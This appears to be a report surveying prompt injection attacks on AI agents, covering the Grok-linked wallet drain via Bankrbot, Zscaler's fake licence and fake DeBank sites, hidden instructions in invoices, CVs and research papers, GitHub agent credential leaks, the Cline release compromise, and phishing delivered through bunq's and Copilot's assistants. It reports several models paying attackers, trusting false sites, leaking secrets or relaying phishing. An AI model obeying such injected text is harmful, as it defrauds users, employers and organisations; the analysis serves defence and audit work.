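Sources agree on the number of tokens but not on their value. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives the figure in its title and another of nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate puts the value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* at $150,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) at about $200,000. DRB was thinly traded, and its price fell after the theft before recovering, so the thief may have received less than the tokens' market value when they were transferred.

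The accounts also differ on how the wallet got permission for such a large transfer. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a digital membership pass recorded on a blockchain, which unlocked the bot's full transfer tools. Giskard (2026), an AI testing company, gives the same account, and according to the AI Incident Database, the attacker reportedly sent the pass. CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker found a pass already in the wallet.

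If the pass was a gift, an outsider could widen the wallet's permissions by sending it something, so the wallet should have been listed as an input. There was a precedent in March 2025, when an account needed 5 million Bankr tokens to create a new token. The Block reports that Grok could launch DRB only because someone from the Bankr community sent its wallet that amount. If the pass was already there, the fault was a standing permission that nobody had reviewed. In either case, the attack needed the handover from Grok to Bankrbot.

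Most accounts say that 80% of the money came back. Deployer gave that figure and said that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. A Cryptopolitan article republished by the exchange MEXC says that Grok's wallet received everything back in other cryptocurrencies, while the AI Incident Database says only that linked funds were "returned or converted". Some reports treated the missing 20% as an informal reward for finding the flaw, but the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called it theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

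## Payment and invoice fraud through hijacked agents

Bankrbot moved Grok's tokens as soon as it read a command. Companies usually put more steps between a request for money and the payment. They need a reason to pay, a record of whom to pay, an invoice that reaches the right queue, and consent from whoever is spending the money. A fraudster needs to corrupt only one of these steps with an injected instruction, and the others may then work as intended. The corrupted step determines which record would expose the fraud.

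Payment and invoice fraud is older than AI agents. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of over a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and asked their accounts payable departments for an electronic payment of nearly $50,000. The emails included a fabricated invoice and what looked like an earlier conversation between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow. The sender apparently used generative AI to write the templates, but the emails were meant to persuade people. With prompt injection, a fraudster can also try to hijack the model that reads the mail.

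### Inventing a reason to pay

In the first of the two campaigns that Zscaler reported in July 2026, the attacker controlled a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The attacker filled the page with keywords so that an agent searching for help with installing the library or fixing problems with it could land there. According to the page, the agent's problem was a missing licence key, and a $3 developer licence would fix it.

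Visitors could pay by card through the payment company Stripe, or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet address. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated and displayed a fake key, so the buyer seemed to have received something. The attacker put the payment demand in parts of the page that software reads but visitors do not see. But the visible page offered human developers the same two ways to pay.

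The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to such sites. The attacker named the repositories as tools for restaurant bookings, visa applications, sneaker releases and other tasks. People might well give these tasks to an agent, and a small fee would not look out of place in any of them.

To find out whether models would pay, Zscaler's research team, ThreatLabz, built an agent with tools for browsing the web and making payments. The system prompt told the agent to work independently and decide which tools to use. The test ran in a closed environment with no real money, and the team set no spending limit so it could measure the greatest possible exposure. The team tested 26 models, and four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

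Zscaler counted models and did not report how many times it ran each one, so the result is not an attack success rate. On another run, a model that paid might refuse, or one of the other 22 might pay. The result also depends on the agent, since a commercial product might ask the user before spending anything or have no means of paying. The missing spending limit probably mattered less, because a $3 payment would be under most limits.

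A model that ignored every hidden instruction could still conclude from the false documentation on the visible page that the task required a licence, as a human developer might. A filter that looks for injected instructions would not prevent that mistake.

To expose this kind of fraud, a company needs a record of where the reason for paying first appeared. For most business purchases, that is a purchase order or an employee's request made before the supplier asked for money. The invented accounts-payable company's agent checks this at step 3 by matching each invoice to an order. An agent that buys things online may have no order to match, so its log has to show the original task, the pages it read and the payment. If the first mention of a licence was on a page belonging to the payee, the payee supplied the reason for paying. This does not prove fraud, since honest sellers also announce their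 own prices, but it is a reason to ask a person before paying.

### Changing who receives the money

A fraudster can also redirect the payment of a genuine debt. The town of Surfside Beach, South Carolina, lost $545,000 this way in 2026. According to Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the fraudster used a single email from a lookalike address to tell the town to pay for an infrastructure project by electronic transfer instead of by check. The project was routine, so a request for payment was no surprise.

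That was ordinary email fraud. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* describes how an injection could have the same result, using a hypothetical invoice with a note that makes an agent change a supplier's bank account. The damage depends on what the agent can edit. In the invented company, the agent can only read supplier records, so an injected instruction could put a false account number on a payment proposal but not in the supplier's record. If an agent can edit the records, one instruction could redirect every later payment to that supplier. Comparing new invoices with the record would no longer help, because the record would contain the attacker's account.

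The change history of the supplier record would show this fraud, provided it includes the old account number, who or what changed it, and the evidence for the change. If the only evidence is a message from the supplier's address, nobody has confirmed the change independently. Earlier payments can also help. If a supplier has used one account for six years and suddenly uses another, the company should call the supplier on a number it already had.

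A new supplier has no earlier payments to compare against, but the name on the bank account may still reveal fraud. IRONSCALES's *The $47,320 Invoice That Came With a W-9* describes a fake invoice sent with a completed W-9, the US form on which a supplier gives its tax number. Many finance departments require this form before a first payment, so an agent that only checked for missing documents would have found no problem. Malware scanners didn't flag the files either, because they contained no malware. But the invoice was in a company's name, and the payment was to go to an individual's account.

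An attacker can change the amount as well as the payee. In a laboratory test by Forcepoint, an unprotected model summarised a normal email and a version with a hidden injection. The summary of the injected email showed an invoice amount more than five times the real one, gave different dates and left out much of the information. Forcepoint set its success criteria in advance but tested only one summariser, so the test shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The approver would have to open the original invoice to see the change.

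### The false DeBank site

The second campaign Zscaler found misdirected people earlier, while they were looking for the right website. It impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking investments in decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains). The attacker registered a web address resembling DeBank's and filled the site with keywords and false details about its publisher. Hidden text told models to treat the site as DeBank's official one and recommend it first, including to people who asked whether DeBank was safe.

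The site contained nothing about payments, so ThreatLabz removed the payment tools from its agent. It then gave the agent the content of web pages and asked which addresses were trustworthy for DeBank. Zscaler reports the results for the same 26 models under three conditions:

| What the agent had to work with | Models that trusted the false site |
|---|---|
| The genuine DeBank site supplied for comparison | None |
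| The false site and other web sources, without the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| The false site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Two of the 26 models failed, one in each of two conditions. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* gives only the total, which makes it look as if both models failed the same test.

Zscaler concludes that models do better when they have a genuine reference. This is plausible, because a model with both sites can compare them, but the difference between one failure and none is too small to establish it, especially without repeated runs. More material did not always help either. GPT-5.4 went wrong with other sources available, but Zscaler does not list it among the models that failed when given only the false site.

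A company can keep a list of the genuine web addresses of the banks, exchanges and suppliers it already uses, and have ordinary code check each new address against it instead of relying on a model's judgement. Without that list to expose a false site, someone might follow the agent's recommendation and type a password into the attacker's page. Zscaler also warns that the agent's wrong answer could end up in a document index.

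### Routing a false invoice into a trusted queue

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security wrote that prompt injection against agents that manage mailboxes was "mostly proof of concept". On 22 October, the company observed a real attempt. It reported the campaign on 26 October, according to its overview, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail.

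The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 each that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's own company, included a fabricated chain of replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire, which gave the controller a reason to hurry.

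So far this closely resembles the fraud that Microsoft described. But the emails also contained an instruction, hidden from human readers, for an AI agent to forward the message with the PDF invoice unchanged to what looked like an accounts payable address at the target company. The address included a variation of the controller's username, so Trent infers that the attacker had researched the targets.

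Sublime Security uses "direct" injection for attempts to make an email agent take an action, and "indirect" for hidden text meant to make a security filter misjudge a message. Under the more common definition, both are indirect.

The instruction asked the agent only to forward the invoice, not to pay anyone or reveal any data. Forwarding was enough because the invoice, which came from a stranger posing as an executive, would then come from the financial controller's mailbox, and a clerk could reasonably take it as the controller's request to pay. Trent notes that the forwarded invoice could also start an automated intake process or reach someone who expects to receive invoices this way. Some security checks apply only to mail from outside, so a message between colleagues may avoid them.

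Suppose the financial controller's assistant at the invented accounts-payable company followed the instruction. The invoice would arrive in the shared mailbox, and the model at step 1 would classify it correctly. At step 3, the agent would find no purchase order and would search earlier correspondence for an explanation. The forwarded email contains one, a fabricated conversation that seems to involve the chief executive. If the agent accepted this explanation, the approver at step 5 would see a payment proposal with a plausible reason. The controller's assistant would have contributed to the fraud without any access to the finance system.

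The forward went to a destination inside the target company, so blocking mail to outsiders would not have prevented it. Willison's lethal trifecta does not cover it for the same reason. Meta's suggestion to limit unchecked emails to trusted recipients might not have helped either, because most companies would trust their own accounts payable department.

Sublime tested the message on several models. According to Trent, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent names no models and gives no counts, so a success rate can't be calculated. The results also don't show whether an agent with permission to forward mail would have done so. If a summary omits the hidden text, the software may have removed the text before it reached the model, or the model may have read it and left it out.

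The mail server's log would record the forward, but the log would be most useful if the assistant had its own identity. If the assistant acts under the controller's name, the log will show that the controller forwarded the invoice. Accounts payable can also check the original sender, here an outside address using an executive's name. They can then look for a purchase order or a record that somebody received the service, since a false invoice normally has neither.

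The same month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. In July, Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals regularly using hidden instructions in email. By October attackers had clearly begun to try it, but two reports do not show that the practice was common, and both companies sell email protection.

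### Buying or refunding without consent

Shopping agents search for products, compare prices and place orders on a customer's behalf. In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for communication between such agents and shops. Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* presents two scenarios, developed with help from language models, of how criminals might abuse the protocol. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the article reports no test of whether the attacks would work.

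In the first scenario, the attacker runs a website that collects discount offers. A customer's agent visits it just before checkout to look for a coupon, and a hidden instruction makes the agent add a $100 digital gift card to the order, with the attacker as recipient. The order is a cart mandate, a digital contract that states what the customer is buying and for whom. If the customer's screen shows only the total, the agent might explain the extra $100 as tax or fees, and the customer might approve it.

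This attack works only if the agent follows the instruction, the shop accepts the extra item, and the customer misses a $100 increase. The customer would probably miss it more easily on a $900 television than on a $30 shirt. An itemised order would reveal the gift card and its recipient, but an investigator could wrongly conclude from the approved mandate that the customer agreed to buy the card. To judge whether the customer consented, the shop would also need a record of what the screen displayed and what the customer had asked the agent to buy.

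Unit 42 expects the customer to notice the charge only when they see their bank statement, and then to dispute it. The shop could lose both the money and the customer's trust, even though the injection was on someone else's website.

In the second scenario, a criminal lists a cheap item on an online marketplace and hides an instruction in the product page. An agent handling a return later reads the page to learn how returns work. The instruction makes the agent skip checking that the item was sent back and request an immediate refund with a false tracking number. Unit 42 imagines criminals using bots to start 10,000 such returns in an hour, which could drain a retailer's cash before its staff arrive for work.

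The main weakness here is in the shop's own system. If a customer's agent can obtain a refund without proof of return, a criminal can run their own agent and ask for one without using a hidden instruction. Injection matters more if the shop's agent decides on the refund, as in the earlier example of a complaint that manipulates a refund agent. In both cases, the shop can compare refunds with the carrier's scans and the warehouse's record of goods received. A tracking number from the customer is not enough, because the customer may have made it up or it may have come from an injected instruction.

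These scenarios will matter more if people let agents do much of their shopping. Unit 42 cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain & Company that agents will handle 15% to 25% of online sales by 2030. Gift card fraud and returns fraud are already common, so criminals could use existing methods to make money from hijacked agents.

### Attempts and losses

Some reports of Zscaler's findings present attempted fraud as actual losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses" and classifies them as an incident on the grounds that the harm has already happened. The headline of SecurityWeek's article can give the same impression, although the only agent payments in the article are from Zscaler's test.

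Zscaler reports no case of a customer's agent paying either attacker. The wallet in the false documentation had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier attacks. Even a payment of exactly 0.0012 ether could have come from a human developer, because human developers saw the same offer. Card payments through Stripe would not appear in the wallet. The campaign's losses are therefore unknown and could be zero.

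Zscaler adds to the confusion by saying its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The malicious sites were real, but Zscaler tested the models in a closed environment with no money at risk.

Trent likewise describes no case of an agent forwarding the October invoice or a company paying it. The Grok transfer did move real tokens, and Surfside Beach lost money to an email that didn't need prompt injection.

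An email aimed at both a person and an agent also makes it harder to establish what caused a loss. If a company had paid the $88,000, the controller might have forwarded the invoice after believing the visible message, or the assistant might have forwarded it after reading the hidden one. The payment record would look the same either way. To find out which happened, the company would need the original email, a log of the assistant's tool calls, and a way to distinguish the assistant's actions from the controller's.

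## Corrupted reviews, hiring decisions and software pipelines

In the frauds described so far, the attacker wants a payment. Many organisations also use a model to decide which advertisements may run, which job candidates get an interview, or which bug reports deserve attention. Such a model can be worth attacking even if it has no tools and never handles money, because the attacker only wants to change its decision.

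Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that a CV screener reverses the usual trust between an assessor and the material, because the candidate supplies the material. Most suppliers who write to an accounts department want the department to work properly, whereas nearly everyone who submits something to a gatekeeper wants it accepted, and a few will cheat to achieve this.

A false approval is also hard to notice. A weak application that a model approves looks like the others that passed, and the candidate who lost the place never finds out, whereas a supplier whose payment went to the wrong account eventually complains. The organisation may discover the problem only if it monitors its approval rates or has people recheck a sample of decisions.

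### The advertisement reviewer

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer had also included text that visitors could not see, which was meant for an automated ad reviewer and falsely presented the advertisement as already approved. The page contained 24 injection attempts with the same aim, hidden in different ways, so one might still reach the model even if the reviewer's software removed most of them.

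Unit 42 knew of no earlier report of a malicious injection designed to get past an AI ad reviewer. It also knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer, although it used the word "bypass" in its heading for the case and some secondary reports treat the attempt as successful.

Each of the 24 attempts also gave a platform a chance to catch the page. An honest advertiser has no reason to hide messages to the reviewer, so a platform can reject the page or send it to a person as soon as it finds a hidden message, without deciding whether the glasses are genuine. It would need to check the page after a browser had finished loading it, because a script added some of the hidden text during loading.

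### Hidden text in CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of CVs. Its detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions.

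Zhang and colleagues call this data injection. It deceives the screener without giving a model any instructions, and it can also fool older software that searches for keywords. Applicants were already doing it in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen CVs.

The study's percentages imply that only about 140 of the CVs contained instructions, or one in 1,400. This is still more than 50 times the rate of injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages. But if the invented accounts-payable company's mail resembled these CVs, about seven, not 100, of its 10,000 monthly messages would contain an injected instruction.

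The study's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the detailed figures show a peak in 2024. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs until the end of 2023, about 1.2% in 2024, and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Instructions made up 4.3% of the injections in the older collection and 9.5% in the newer one, so their share may be growing. The difference may instead reflect different applicants, because the two collections came from different sources.

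The 1% figure is uncertain. Manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, often caused by decorative text or fragments left by document converters. An employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant would reject some honest people. Zhang and colleagues consider 1% a lower bound because the detector may also miss cases. They found no missed cases in a random sample of 100 CVs that two detectors had cleared, but with a sample that small, the true rate among cleared CVs could still be as high as about 3%.

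Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, because the data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. Laboratory experiments give some idea of what could happen. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked groups of ten candidates for an IT support job, with and without injected text. The stronger candidates had ten years of experience and the weaker ones had five.

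Barach summarises controlled work of this kind, in which injected self-promotion reliably improves a candidate's rank when the candidates are similar and few of them cheat. It can also lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The advantage collapses when many candidates do it. Because moving one candidate up a ranking pushes others down, the practice harms honest applicants as well as the employer.

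In Barach's own benchmark, every injected CV manipulated the unprotected screener. But the screener was a simulation that Barach had programmed to obey instructions it recognised, so the result does not measure how often real models comply.

An employer can catch both kinds of hidden text by comparing the text that software extracts from the file with the text visible on the page. hireEZ now uses two detectors that look for this difference. A filter that searches only for instructions would miss most of the cheating, because a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a CV.

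### Instructions to reviewers in research papers

In peer review, academic journals and conferences ask researchers to judge one another's papers. Many forbid reviewers from having a language model write the review, but some reviewers do it anyway. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that AI assisted at least 15.8% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. An author can therefore guess that a model may read the paper, even if the conference hasn't automated anything. The conference can't include this step when it maps its workflow, because the reviewers who use a model don't disclose it.

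In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public site for research papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 of these papers. Some of the instructions were just requests for a positive review, while others were detailed evaluation frameworks. Other papers may also have contained hidden instructions, because an author could send reviewers a version with them and later publish one without them.

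It is unclear how much these instructions helped. *Publish to Perish* (2025) includes a small test of some found on arXiv. The model listed weaknesses despite a hidden instruction not to, and it gave a very high rating both with and without the hidden text.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that instructions aimed at the whole review modestly raised the scores but hardly changed the comments. An editor who read both might therefore notice that they did not match. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the field, also cites studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and led models to report fewer weaknesses.

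Authors can raise the score a model gives their paper without using hidden instructions, so removing those instructions would not solve this problem. The same overview describes two methods of rewriting a paper without changing its scientific content. One raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale across three models, and the other by 0.45 points. Even the smaller gain could determine whether a borderline paper is accepted if the editor relied on the model's score.

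Conferences have begun to punish authors who hide instructions in their papers. According to Philosophy News, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has explicitly banned the practice. The site quotes an unnamed author who said a major conference had rejected a paper over a hidden prompt, although its policy did not explicitly forbid hidden prompts. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the organisers may reject papers by people who break its rules, and may give those people's names to other conferences and journals that ask.

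### Conference organisers' own hidden text

Conference organisers have used the same technique to catch reviewers who use AI. Nihar Shah, scientific integrity chair for ICML 2026, led an effort to add hidden prompts to every submitted paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. A reviewer reading the paper normally would not see the hidden text, but a model given the file could follow it and leave a recognisable sign in the review.

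*AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that ICML's organisers detected 506 reviewers who had used a model when the rules did not allow it. Of these, 51 had done so in more than half of their reviews, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

ICML punished many of the others by rejecting their papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' account, reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. The total of 506 reviewers presumably includes some who had no paper in the conference.

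ICML's check is also the best evidence that hidden text in a paper can work outside a laboratory. Hundreds of reviewers gave papers to models of their own choice, and the models followed instructions that the reviewers had not noticed. But those instructions only called for a harmless sign in the review, and a model may be less likely to follow an instruction to change its verdict. The figures also leave out any models that ignored the instructions and any reviewers who spotted the sign and deleted it.

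NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also used hidden prompts. A researcher named Atito found one in the version of her paper that the organisers had prepared for reviewers. She told The Transmitter that hidden prompts were a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, while Shah called the method "viable and feasible". If organisers add hidden text to papers and also punish authors for hidden text, they need a reliable record of who added what.

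### Agents that sort bug reports and review code

Some software projects on GitHub also use agents as gatekeepers, to sort bug reports and review proposed code changes. Many of these agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated workflows in response to events such as a new bug report. An attacker may want to change an agent's verdict. Some of these workflows can also access credentials for publishing new releases, and anyone who steals those can send altered software to all the project's users.

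Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, eight were meant to forge an agent's verdict. One was disguised as an internal note saying that someone had already reviewed the bug report, so that the sorting agent would let it through. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks, only one model complied with any of them. It complied with four of the eight forgeries and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The numbers are small, but attackers may find it easier to get a wrong label than a secret because adding labels is part of the agent's normal job.

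In another case, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that users requested. In a feature request, one user also asked for a secret bonus of a million points for themselves and told the agent to hide it during review. The attack relied on the agent treating a stranger's request as a specification and required no technical exploit. Comparing the finished code with the visible request could have exposed the bonus.

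Attacks on GitHub also stay where agents can read them. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact, including some in bug reports that the projects had closed. Closing a report doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old reports can still read the injected instruction.

In some projects, agents leave hidden notes for one another in public discussions, for example to claim a task. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge, or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note, and an agent might act on it if it doesn't check who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the agents check the author.

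Many other pipelines are open to attack. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, built a program to trace text from outsiders through 13,392 workflows that use AI. They confirmed 496 exploitable cases, 343 of them previously unknown. Each met the researchers' definition of an exploitable path, but an attack would still succeed only if the model followed the injected text.

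Wang, Hou and colleagues distinguish two ways an outsider's text can affect a workflow. The agent may act on the text directly, for example by running a command, or the model may only produce an answer, which an ordinary script then uses. In one workflow of OpenAI's Codex project, a model read each new bug report and chose labels for it, and a separate step applied them. Taking away the model's tools would not have protected the labels, because the later step applied whatever labels the model chose.

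Projects also have few ready-made ways to limit who can start an agent. The researchers examined 1,033 reusable components for adding AI to a workflow, and only 21 offered an explicit control of this kind. These figures somewhat overstate the shortage, because 301 of the components did not use a language model.

### Aonan Guan's findings

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks, developed with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, on coding agents from three companies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the results, which all three companies confirmed.

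| Agent | What the attacker controlled | What the attacker could obtain | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed change | Credentials, published in the agent's review or log | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one command |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of a bug report | A complete API key | Added warnings to the system prompt |
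| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in a bug report | Secrets, despite three additional layers of protection | Called it a known limitation of the architecture |

The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when the attacker's text arrived. With Copilot, someone on the project first had to assign the bug report to the agent. That person would have seen an ordinary report, because the attacker's text was in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display.

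The agents leaked the stolen credentials by posting them on GitHub itself. To prevent this, a project would have to keep the credentials out of the agents' reach or check what the agents post. Blocking connections to unfamiliar sites would not stop the leak, because the agents needed to post on GitHub to do their jobs.

Guan argued that the underlying problem remained because each agent still had powerful tools and secrets in the same place where it read strangers' text. Google's warnings did not change the Gemini agent's tools. Anthropic removed only one tool, although it could have applied least privilege by limiting its agent to the tools that a security review needs. Guan thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, but did not attempt a full bypass after the change.

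The companies paid Guan for the reports. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* found that none had published a security advisory, so users of older versions might not have known of the risk. That August, researchers presented more flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), a single malicious bug report could let an attacker run code or steal credentials. All three companies released mitigations.

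These were research demonstrations, but by then someone had already published an unauthorised release of a real product whose pipeline had the same weakness.

### The Cline release of 17 February 2026

Cline is an AI coding tool with a command-line version that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how the company's release process became exposed.

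On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new bug reports. Any GitHub user could start it by opening a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that hosted the workflow. The workflow had permission to read the project's code and edit bug reports, but not to change the code or publish a release.

The sorting agent's workflow shared a cache with the workflow that built Cline's nightly releases, which had the publishing credentials. A cache stores files so that workflows don't have to download them again. Willison (2026) explains that both workflows stored their third-party code under the same name, so an attacker who hijacked the sorting agent could put altered files in the cache. The release workflow would later load and run them, giving the attacker access to the credentials.

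Any stranger's bug report had a path to the release credentials through the cache, which the first workflow could write to and the second used as input. Reviewers could have found this path by mapping what each workflow read and wrote, including the cache, but not by listing the sorting agent's GitHub permissions.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one kept working. Cline checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

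On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The main program was identical to the previous version, but installing the package also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. It then checked all releases from the period of exposure against its records and found no other unauthorised ones.

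LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages. Cline called the added software benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. But users received an agent with full access to their systems without their consent, and the attacker could just as easily have added something destructive.

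Prompt injection probably led to the theft of the token. Cline confirms that the flaw existed and that the token was compromised, but it describes what an attacker could have done rather than a recorded attack. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. According to the newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, someone found Khan's test before Khan announced it and used the same weakness against Cline. Khan said in a statement on the AI Incident Database that the test ran on a copy of Cline's repository. Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly workflows, which fits this explanation.

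Cline has since removed the AI sorting workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Its npm releases now carry a signed record of the code and workflow run that produced them, so a package published with a stolen token would stand out. Cline also now tests whether old credentials have stopped working. If it had done that on 9 February, the exposed token would not have worked for the attacker eight days later, however they had obtained it.

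## Deceptive summaries, recommendations and messages at scale

The stolen Cline token let an attacker send software to developers under a name they trusted. An attacker can also exploit trust in an organisation's name by hijacking an assistant that people use to read their mail, check their bank account or compare suppliers. This may work even if the assistant can only answer questions, because the person who reads the answer may take the action the attacker wants.

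In phishing, a criminal tries to get a password or a payment by posing as someone the victim trusts. People learn to spot it by checking the sender's address, the link and whether they were expecting the message. These checks help less when a hijacked assistant delivers the message, because the user has opened the genuine app, asked a question and expects a reply, which appears in the organisation's own design.

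A bank's assistant may be especially convincing. According to bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026), 66% of users in Ireland trusted AI tools from their bank more than generic chatbots. The survey did not test whether they would believe a false security alert.

### The bunq test

bunq is Europe's second-largest digital bank, with more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an AI assistant. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how the security company Blue41 made the assistant deliver a phishing message in a controlled test. The attack had four steps:

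1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02, with an injected instruction in the description of the transfer.
2. The customer asks the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The software fetches the transactions and adds them, including the attacker's description, to the model's input.
4. The model follows the instruction, and the assistant shows the customer what looks like a request from the bank to log in again.

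The attacker needed neither malware nor access to the customer's phone. The assistant could also see the customer's account, so the false request could mention real payments. A criminal sending an ordinary phishing email would first have to guess or steal this information.

bunq already had filters against prompt injection, but they missed this one. On its own, the description looked much like ordinary transaction data, and it became dangerous only when the assistant used it to write an answer.

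Blue41 discussed four changes with the bank:

- giving the model fewer transaction fields written by outsiders;
- separating data from instructions more clearly;
- restricting links to outside sites;
- monitoring the assistant for unusual answers.

Vissers and Van hamme report that Blue41 and bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the flaw, but do not say which of the four changes it made. The first could not solve the whole problem, because customers often need the description to recognise a payment. Restricting links would make it harder to send customers to a false login page, though a message could still give them a criminal's phone number.

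This was a test, described by the security vendor Blue41, which writes that it "helped" bunq without saying whether the bank hired it. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that filters are not enough. It does not report how many attempts it made, so the attack success rate is unknown.

Sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost €200. The attacker would also need 10,000 account numbers and a bank account to send from. The bank could look for similar descriptions across customers' transactions, but its staff would be unlikely to notice the false messages by reading conversations, since bunq's assistant resolves 84% of queries without human involvement.

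### False alerts in Microsoft Copilot

Attackers can exploit email summaries in a similar way, and sending an email costs even less than sending two cents. In *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso describes its tests of Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Text injected into an email could make Copilot add a false security alert to an otherwise normal summary, with a link for the user to "secure" their account.

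Permiso tested three ways of getting a summary in Microsoft's products. The Summarize button in Outlook sometimes detected the injection and refused. The chat pane beside the email was usually more cautious but sometimes complied. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to include the attacker's text. Employees may think of all three as Copilot, so an organisation that tests only one could misjudge its exposure.

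In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put information from them into the attacker's link. Clicking the link could send that information to the attacker. Permiso cautions that the result would depend on the user's permissions and the organisation's other protections.

Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft finished distributing its fixes on 11 March. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) notes that the findings do not indicate widespread use by criminals. Researchers had earlier shown a similar attack on Google Gemini's email summaries, and according to Fox News, Google had not seen anyone exploiting that technique.

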